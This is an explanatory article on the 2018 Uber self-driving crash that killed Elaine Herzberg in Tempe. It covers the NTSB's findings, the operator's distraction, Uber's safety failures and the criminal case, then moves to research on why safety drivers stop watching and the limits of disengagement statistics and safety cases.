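Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this arrangement, which Volvo had helped make possible. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

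After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. Volvo used video from the car to create 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In every version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing. The simulated system recognised her as a hazard from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

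The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions. Slowing down delayed its arrival long enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three versions, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, which probably makes these results too favourable. The results are also better than the system's stated capabilities would suggest. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The Uber car was going 43 to 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so a 28 mph reduction would leave it at about 16 mph.

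Physical tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult dummy crossing the road at speeds of up to 37 mph. City Safety would therefore very probably have made the impact less severe, and may well have prevented it.

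The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, the experimental system was worse at avoiding collisions than the car's standard safety equipment. A driver who looked away at the same moment in an unmodified XC90 would still have had City Safety, Volvo's collision-avoidance system.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. While testing was suspended, its engineers took about nine months to move Uber's radars to a different frequency and work out with Volvo which system should take priority when both tried to brake. These changes allowed City Safety to stay on during automated driving.

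They also corrected both prediction faults. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* (2019), a technical report from the same investigation, notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but does not specify which.

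Uber shortened the suppression period for emergencies in stages and then removed it. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed the system to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. By the same arithmetic as before, these braking changes alone would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe from 39 mph to about 23 mph if the 7 m/s² cap had stayed in place. To prevent the collision, the system would also have had to recognise the danger sooner.

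Uber tested the combined changes by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

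The usual weakness of a replay is that the recorded scene cannot react to the car. That matters little here, because the car had more than 70 metres to stop and needed only about 32 metres under the new limits. A more serious problem is that Uber tested its own fix on a crash its engineers had been studying for months. The result is good evidence that the new software could handle this crash, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a person in a wheelchair or someone pushing a shopping trolley, who might also confuse the software's labelling.

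The replay could not show how often the more responsive system would brake unnecessarily, the problem that suppression was meant to solve. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph. From that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres from the 45 mph allowed in Tempe. At lower speeds the software has more time to check a doubtful object before it must brake hard, so the lack of extra false alarms in Pittsburgh does not show that the new rules would have worked as smoothly on N. Mill Avenue.

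## Why did Uber's safeguards fail, and who was held responsible?

Uber's software held back hard braking and Volvo's braking system was off, so in an emergency Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat, whom the NTSB calls the "primary countermeasure". The operator had to notice the hazard without help from the car, realise that the car was not going to avoid it, and take over in time. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead therefore had some reason to wait to see whether the car would slow down.

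The operator in Tempe was Rafaela Vasquez, who was 44 and had worked for Uber since June 2017. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the test loop 73 times in automated mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and drug use as factors, although nobody tested her for drugs after the crash.

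### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip. In the roughly 39 minutes the car spent on public roads before the crash, it was moving for 31.5 minutes. She spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of N. Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At the 45 mph limit, a car travels more than 500 metres in 26.5 seconds.

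In the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg. Vasquez looked up again with about one second left.

Courthouse News reports that Tempe police similarly found that her eyes were off the road for almost 7 of the nearly 22 minutes the car was moving.

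The camera had also filmed her in Uber's garage about 15 minutes before the drive began, taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console. Streaming records show her account played the television show *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she was using the tablet on which operators reported unusual events. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it during the last 19 minutes of the trip.

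According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on the company phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records can't settle whether she was watching the show, because they only establish that it was playing. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but in both accounts she was looking at a phone instead of the road.

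### Whether a watchful operator could have stopped the car

Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards the site at 5 mph while an officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at the edge of the road. The driver could see her from 637 feet away, but the test was easy because the car was moving slowly and the driver knew there was someone to look for.

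The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg when the radar did, because the car was still on a bend. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit her, when she had just entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time.

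That figure is probably too strict. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a stopping car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed in the same time. Stopping from 45 mph at full braking takes about 22 metres, which leaves 52 of the 74 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, for the driver to react.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time Vasquez, the operator, looked up, she no longer had enough room to stop, however quickly she reacted.

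The accident-analysis website Visual Expert criticises the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people supervising a self-driving car perform much worse than people driving a conventional one. If that is right, a calculation that assumes an attentive driver overstates how much protection Uber could expect from any operator, even one without a phone.

### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber banned phone use in its test cars. A poster in the Tempe garage read "It Can Wait" and showed a driver staring at a phone, according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*. Uber covered the ban in new operators' first week of training and included it in a booklet of company policies, but did not ask them to sign it.

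Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them and used a laptop to follow the car's path and label unusual events. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had started as the second person in the car and began training to work alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

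The second person's main job was to record data, but the NTSB also counted them as a safeguard because they could spot hazards the driver missed and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Without a second person, the driver also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

Removing the second person also weakened Uber's enforcement of the phone ban. The company encouraged operators to report one another, and managers usually checked in-car video only after someone reported a possible violation. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report a violation.

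Uber said managers also made random checks, but it could not document how often. It had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, and supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Managers made few checks, but those checks showed them before the crash that some operators were breaking the phone ban. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken it. Uber's disciplinary policy allowed dismissal for using a phone while operating a vehicle, but the company dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. We can't tell from this number how common phone use was, because Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation.

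### Uber's safety organisation

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous, despite having no experience in safety management.

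The unit also failed to enforce rules it did have. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random during employment and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one. Her supervisor arrived at the scene immediately after the crash and did not ask her to take a test. The NTSB did not think drugs had affected her driving, but it treated the missing tests as a sign of poor safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk.

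Uber had no programme for managing fatigue. A memo in February 2018 reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished. Operators could drive for up to ten hours in total. Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named one probable cause and two groups of contributing factors, in this order:

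1. The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.
3. Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's transportation department by overseeing the tests too weakly.

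The finding about Herzberg is less certain than this summary suggests. The NTSB said the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment, but investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. In their detailed finding, they said only that drug use was "possibly" the reason she crossed as she did.

Arizona law required the pedestrian to give way, but it also required drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the foreseeable risk of jaywalking. The software could have made the same errors with a sober person crossing at the same place.

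The city also changed the median after the crash. It put rocks in place of the brick pattern that looked like a path, and made the no-crossing signs visible from the median as well as from the road. The NTSB described these changes but did not list the median's design as a contributing factor.

Arizona's oversight was weak. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to submit an application, so Uber had not needed to explain to the state how it would keep its operators attentive.

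### Was the operator the cause or the last safeguard to fail?

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez was trained for that job, had a clear view of the pedestrian, and knew that Uber banned phones. She also put the phone in place before the drive began, so it is hard to argue that her attention just drifted during a dull shift. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction.

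Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by naming Vasquez as the probable cause. The NTSB's report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also finds that Uber's safety culture helped create the conditions for it. If her distraction was a typical effect of the job, Uber, which designed the job, could have predicted it.

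In a concurring statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and said that Uber's managers, as well as Vasquez, had been complacent. He thought the managers had removed the second person partly because the tests were going so well. He also thought Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety.

Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Uber had kept Volvo's braking system on. Asking whether the crash would have happened without a particular failure therefore does not settle the dispute over who was responsible.

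How much Vasquez's conduct explains the crash depends on how unusual she was among Uber's operators. If many of them also looked at their phones, replacing her with a colleague would have made little difference, and the fault lay mainly in the way Uber ran the tests. Footage from Uber's cameras could have helped to show how common this was, but the NTSB report analyses only Vasquez's gaze on that trip.

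The 18 violations suggest that the operator was not a rare exception, though streaming a show for a whole trip may have been rare. More clearly, Uber had several inexpensive ways to find out what its operators were doing. Reviewing a few minutes of video from one such trip would very probably have exposed the problem.

### The criminal case

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but does not assign blame or decide legal responsibility. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the accidents they cover.

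Prosecutors first considered whether Uber was criminally liable. Yavapai County took the case from neighbouring Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019, the Yavapai County attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where she was charged with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of Driverless Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) asked whether Uber should be "off the hook" just because it was not behind the wheel.

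Her lawyers made the same argument in court. According to Phoenix New Times, their motion claimed that Uber, with help from Governor Doug Ducey and Tempe police, had knowingly put the public and its own operators at risk to stay competitive. The motion relied heavily on the NTSB's criticisms of the company.

On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that the conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

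Vasquez's lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He told the judge that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash would eventually happen. The county attorney said the sentence reflected both mitigating and aggravating factors. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much Uber was to blame.

Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off Vasquez, whom it had already suspended.

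### How Uber reorganised its tests

When Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The other handled the tablet and also watched the road. Both had to complete new training on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communicating with each other, then pass a written test and a driving test. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

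A new camera system now monitored the person in the driver's seat. If they looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime in the car and sent a report to their supervisor, who checked the video. In Tempe, the chime would probably have sounded many times before the crash. But the system could not detect whether someone facing the road was paying attention to it, so it was better at preventing phone use than daydreaming.

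Uber set up a separate safety department under a manager with long experience in the field. It transferred operator training and operational safety from the operations department to the new one, so the people running the tests no longer supervised their own safety. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Each operator signed the phone policy, and Uber gave the NTSB records showing it was carrying out drug tests.

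The NTSB said these changes had begun to address Uber's failings. The company was also building a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. In May 2019, it told investigators that the system would take four to five years to put fully in place. At that point, its cars had been back on public roads for five months, but only on the short, slow Pittsburgh loop.

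## Why do safety drivers stop watching?

Safety drivers stop watching because a good test car almost never needs them to intervene. It is hard to stay alert for hours with nothing to do, and each uneventful mile gives drivers another reason to believe the car will drive safely without them. Drivers who believe this can react too late even with their eyes on the road, so keeping them off their phones solves only part of the problem.

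A safety driver's attention is rarely needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a car averages 25 miles per hour and makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles. It then makes one every 400 hours, or about every ten weeks of full-time driving. The chance that a mistake begins during a five-second glance away is about 1 in 290,000. Almost every glance is harmless, so drivers can keep glancing away for weeks without finding out that it is dangerous. But a driver who looks away a third of the time will miss the start of about a third of the mistakes.

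### Experiments on watching machines

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double steps. In results he published in 1948, their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. They also took longer to respond. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback on their performance all helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

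A street is more interesting to look at than a dial, but Mackworth's participants had several signals to find in each session, while the safety driver in the example above would wait ten weeks for one.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People who rarely control the machine get out of practice, yet they have to step in when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Safety drivers can keep up their ordinary driving skills by driving manually, but that gives them little practice at noticing a software mistake and correcting it within seconds.

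*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people supervise a good but imperfect machine. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a computer. In the main test, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for faults on a set of gauges, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, it switched every ten minutes between catching most faults and catching only about half. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine never changed were much worse than the others at noticing missed faults.

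*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 participants, gives more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The routine caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting, leaving the human two or seven to catch. People whose routine switched between the settings were soon catching more than 80% of the faults left to them, but the rate stayed low for people whose routine kept to one setting. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off without warning. The people who had used the unchanging routine then improved, but they did not catch up with the others.

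To the researchers' surprise, people with a consistently good routine did no worse than people with a consistently poor one. The harm seems to have come from reliability that never varied, which complicates the idea that people watch less carefully as a machine gets better. But even the good routine missed a fault every five minutes on average. A car that failed that often at 25 miles per hour would fail about every two miles, so the experiment is weak evidence about failures that are weeks apart.

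When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This supports giving safety drivers nothing to do except watch, and counts against Uber's decision to have them use a tablet as well. But a driver with a single task may still become less alert during a shift, since the attention of Mackworth's participants declined even though they had only one task.

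### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, most of whom worked for the carmaker Volvo, had 76 drivers supervise a real car on a test track. The car seemed to drive itself very reliably, but a person in the back seat was driving it. It followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

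The drivers had reason to expect such an event. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and had given objects in the lane as an example of something the system could not handle. They also reminded drivers to look at the road if their eyes wandered. The obstacle was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, as the car came over a crest, before the vehicle in front hid it again.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video of the same 76 drivers to see when each one reacted. None of the 21 who crashed had braked. About half of them began to steer, but too late, and about a third never touched the wheel. Nearly all 21 said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

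Afterwards, the drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. But drivers who had just hit the obstacle while waiting for the car to avoid it may have been more likely to report having trusted the car, so the study can't establish how much of the difference trust caused.

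These drivers were not professionals, and they knew they were in an experiment on a track with no other traffic. Some may have doubted that the researchers would let them hit anything dangerous. A trained safety driver would probably do better than they did after half an hour. But a safety driver may have spent months in a car that handled nearly everything, and would then have more reason to wait for it to act.

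A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found a gap between seeing and acting. People supervising a car that steered and braked for itself made their first evasive move later than people driving by hand, with less time left before a collision, but there was no consistent sign that they were slower to look at the hazard. Most people driving by hand acted before the hazard became urgent.

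Around 2012, Google lent prototypes to employees for motorway driving, on the condition that they watched the road. Cameras in the cars showed that some stopped watching, and one turned round to search the back seat at motorway speed. Google then gave up on developing a car that would rely on its owner to supervise it.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control from an automated system. In most experiments, the car gives an alert and researchers measure the time from that alert until the driver steers or brakes. Pipkorn and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how drivers respond when the car gives no alert.

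A test car's most dangerous failures are likely to come without a useful alert, because the software has to detect a problem before it can warn anyone. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Without an alert, the driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not dealing with it, and decide to step in before moving a hand or foot. Takeover times measured from an alert leave out most of this, so they underestimate how long a safety driver needs. In later test-track work with the same kind of obstacle, fewer drivers crashed when the car alerted them to take over beforehand.

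Drivers also do better when they can anticipate a failure. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise situations in which an automated car would predictably fail, then compared their responses to those failures and to unpredictable ones. Before a predictable failure, the drivers changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. A company can therefore teach its safety drivers every weakness it knows about, but not the unknown weaknesses that road tests are meant to find.

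### Why a better car can be more dangerous to test

Koopman and Osyk argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that the safety of a road test depends on the car and the safety driver together. A safety case should therefore show that the driver is alert, can respond in time and handles failures correctly, and that the car fails in ways a human can realistically supervise.

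The rate of crashes that the system causes is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver does not catch:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures missed

The share missed includes failures that the driver notices but handles badly, for example by swerving into another lane. The table uses invented numbers for a car that improves over time while its driver becomes less attentive:

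| Miles between failures | Failures the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 5 | 5 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 | 20 million |
| 100 million | All | 100 million |

Between the first two rows, the car comes to fail one-hundredth as often, but crashes become twice as frequent because the driver misses 200 times as large a share of the failures. If the driver had missed no more than 1 failure in 10, the better car would have been at least as safe to test as the worse one. Further down the table, better software makes testing safer again, because the car keeps improving while the share of failures the driver misses cannot rise above 100%.

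A car that makes mistakes every few minutes keeps its driver alert, although the driver may tire or respond wrongly. As the software improves, failures become too rare to keep the driver's attention but are still common enough to cause crashes. Koopman and Osyk call this stage the "valley of degraded supervision". A company that relaxes supervision because its software has improved may do so just when the driver's attention matters most. Uber may have done this when it removed the second person from its test cars in 2017.

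The valley appears only if the share of failures that drivers miss grows faster than the failure rate falls. Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, and the experiments do not settle whether this happens. Parasuraman and colleagues found no difference between constantly good and constantly poor automation, though over a narrow range of reliability, and Victor and colleagues tested only one failure per driver. There is good evidence that some supervisors react too late after a long run without trouble. Whether this is enough to make tests more dangerous as the software improves may depend on the company.

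The severity of the crashes matters too. A self-driving car that crashes once every 5 million miles would crash about a tenth as often as human drivers, who have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles in the RAND figures. But if it crashes because it doesn't brake for pedestrians, and every such crash kills someone, its death rate would be about 18 times that of human drivers.

A company would also struggle to show that its drivers are as good as it assumes. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1 failure in 1,000, they would have to catch about 3,000 failures in a row. If the car fails once every 10,000 miles, that takes about 30 million miles of testing. For the car that fails once in a million miles, drivers would have to catch about 30 failures in a row to show that they miss no more than 1 in 10, which also takes about 30 million miles.

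### What companies can do about it

Uber put a second person back in its test cars after the crash. The evidence for doing so comes more from the NTSB's investigation than from experiments. If each person independently missed 1 failure in 5, they would both miss the same failure only 1 time in 25. In practice their lapses are not independent, because they sit through the same dull hours and each may rely on the other to watch. The second person also usually has no brake pedal, and a spoken warning takes time. The main benefit is probably that the driver is less likely to pick up a phone when a colleague is in the next seat.

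Attention cameras are good at detecting when a driver looks away. On the Volvo test track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. That would have made a large difference in Tempe, but it did not prevent the 21 crashes on the track. Pipkorn and colleagues report that drivers who had looked at the road less during the half-hour, or had been slow to respond to reminders, were more likely to crash. A company could use records like these to find drivers who need a break or a different job. But drivers whose gaze stayed unusually fixed on the centre of the road were also more likely to crash, and a camera that checks only whether someone is facing forwards would rate them as attentive.

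Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference on the track. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). The rule may help more with other failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers coped better with a drift when they had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to look at the road. Uber's rule that hands should hover near the wheel may have helped with such failures, but the track results give little reason to think it would make a driver notice a pedestrian sooner.

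Laboratory experiments strongly support short shifts, because attention began to slip within about half an hour. Even Uber's stricter rules after the crash allowed two hours in the driver's seat without a break, four times as long as it took Mackworth's participants to decline. Two trained people could swap seats every half-hour, but the one resting would need to do something other than watch the road to get a real break. Periods of manual driving might also help. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people who took a task back by hand after ten minutes of automation showed no lasting loss of skill.

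Planted failures address the cause more directly, by giving the driver something to find. A company would make its car behave wrongly from time to time and record whether the driver caught it. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watched better when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that this could work. Planted failures also give drivers feedback, which helped in Mackworth's experiments. The company could also measure how many failures drivers miss without waiting for real ones. If its drivers caught all of about 30 planted failures, it could show that they miss no more than about 1 in 10 failures of that kind.

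Planting a failure on a public road to test a safety driver creates the danger that the driver is there to prevent. On a closed course nobody else is at risk, but drivers know they are being tested and will watch more carefully. A milder fault, such as braking slightly late for an empty junction, is safer to plant but may not show how the driver would react to a pedestrian. Drivers may also learn to recognise the planted faults, or assume that anything strange is another test.

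DeGuzman's results suggest that training can improve how people respond to failures the company can describe. Training did much less on the Volvo test track, where 60 of the 76 drivers had received detailed classroom instruction and the other 16 written instructions. Weeks of practice with a dummy that steps into the road may well work better than a lesson, because drivers experience the car failing to stop. But they then return to a car that nearly always stops, so a company would have to repeat the practice to keep that experience fresh.

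SAE International's J3018, a guidance document for testing prototype automated cars on public roads, combines several of these measures. It covers how companies should select, train and manage safety drivers. Companies can follow it voluntarily, and regulators can require it for a permit. Following it shows that a company has sensible procedures, but the company still has to measure what its drivers miss to know whether those procedures work.

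### Failures that leave too little time

Even a perfectly attentive driver needs time to see that the car is making a mistake. When a car approaches a pedestrian, a driver who expects it to brake has no evidence of a fault until the car passes the point where it would normally start braking. The driver then has until the last moment when full braking would still stop the car in time.

Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) and could brake at 9 m/s² in an emergency. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it starts braking about 67 metres from the pedestrian. Full braking takes about 22 metres, so the driver has the remaining 45 metres, or 2.2 seconds, to notice that the car hasn't slowed and to hit the brake. If the car normally brakes at 5 m/s², the driver has only 0.9 seconds. At 7 m/s², the maximum in Uber's system, the driver has 0.3 seconds. A driver who needs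 1.5 seconds to notice and brake could prevent the collision only in the first case.

A car that brakes early and gently is therefore easier to supervise than one that brakes late and hard, even if both normally stop safely. Lower speeds do not make supervision easier. At 25 mph, a car that brakes gently leaves its driver only about 1.2 seconds, because it can get closer before it starts to slow. Driving slowly still protects pedestrians by making any impact less severe.

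A company can give its drivers more time by telling them to take over whenever they are in doubt. Uber instead expected its drivers to wait until a collision was imminent. Earlier takeovers are safer, but many would be unnecessary, and the engineers wouldn't see how the car would have handled the situation. They can recover some of that information by simulating what would have happened next, within the limits of the simulator.

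Some failures leave the driver almost no time to react, whatever instructions they have been given. If a car passing a cyclist with one metre to spare suddenly steers towards them, accelerating sideways at 3 m/s², it reaches the cyclist in about 0.8 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might resist the turn by reflex, but one who first has to work out what is happening will be too late. To protect the cyclist reliably, the car needs an independent system that limits sudden steering or blocks the command before the wheels turn.

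## What happens when the trained safety driver is replaced or removed?

When a company removes the safety driver, nobody on board can correct a mistake the software has not detected. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because its software did not detect that she was underneath. Tesla instead lets its customers supervise the system in their own cars, on roads they choose.

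Before removing a trained driver, a company needs evidence that the car can drive safely without one. The best-known figure, miles driven between disengagements, is poor evidence of that.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, California required companies with test permits to report their disengagements and test miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The lowest rate any manufacturer achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 (one every 5,100 miles) to 76 in 2019 (one every 13,200 miles), according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

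The rate of reported takeovers depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Under section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, a takeover counted only if the technology had failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately, so someone had to judge whether each takeover had been necessary.

In an invented example, a car gets into 40 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles and would crash in two of them if nobody stepped in. A cautious driver takes over in all 40. If the company reports them all, it has one disengagement every 2,500 miles and no crashes. A bold driver takes over in only five, including the two dangerous ones, and is too late in one of those. The company then has one disengagement every 20,000 miles and one crash. Judged by miles per disengagement, the same software looks eight times as good with the bold driver.

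A company that wants a good rate therefore has a reason to tell its drivers to wait. It can also improve the rate by testing on quiet roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers choose different vehicles, routes and test strategies, so the rate reflects those choices too. The California reports also left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

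Even within one company, a falling disengagement rate can mean either that the software has improved or that the drivers have stopped noticing its mistakes. A driver who is looking at a phone does not disengage the system, so the rate can fall as supervision gets worse, making an inattentive driver look unnecessary. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a company can use the trend in disengagements to plan its testing, but should not extrapolate it to decide whether a car is safe.

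Engineers learn more from a safety driver's takeover when they work out what would have happened without it. Waymo (2020) describes doing this by simulation. Its engineers take the recording up to the moment the driver took over, let the software keep driving in the simulator, and model how other road users would have responded. If the simulated car hits someone, they estimate how severe the collision would have been. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applies this method to the company's own test driving.

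With this method, an unnecessary takeover does not count against the car, because the simulated drive has no crash. Waymo acknowledges that simulating pedestrians and cyclists adds uncertainty.

California has since changed its reporting rules. Under regulations finalised in April 2026, companies report system failures that affect the driving task instead of disengagements. The California DMV explained that industry and other interested parties wanted the new measure partly to avoid reporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The change should reduce the number of irrelevant reports somewhat, though companies may still have to judge which failures are relevant.

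### What a safety case adds

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "a car with nobody in it is acceptably safe on certain streets at certain hours." The company breaks this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians after dark and can stop if its main brakes fail, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim. If Uber had written a safety case in 2017, it would have had to show that an operator working alone would keep watching the road. Uber had little evidence of that, because its managers rarely looked at the recordings.

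UL 4600, a standard written by the testing company Underwriters Laboratories with Edge Case Research, sets out what such a document should contain for a self-driving car. According to Waymo's 2020 paper, companies following the standard can choose their engineering methods but should show that the car is "acceptably safe", since no car is free of risk.

The case also has to cover hardware, because a human driver is a backup for the brakes and steering. Waymo's cars have a second set of actuators, the devices that steer the wheels and apply the brakes, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main computer fails.

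Waymo has published more about its method than about its standards. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a new version of its system:

- Three concern the design: hazards, cybersecurity, and whether the system meets its written requirements.
- Six concern driving: predicted collisions, avoiding collisions that other people start, situations that could cause severe injuries, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, traffic rules, and blocking the road.
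- Three concern how the company handles bugs, unresolved risks and problems found on the road.

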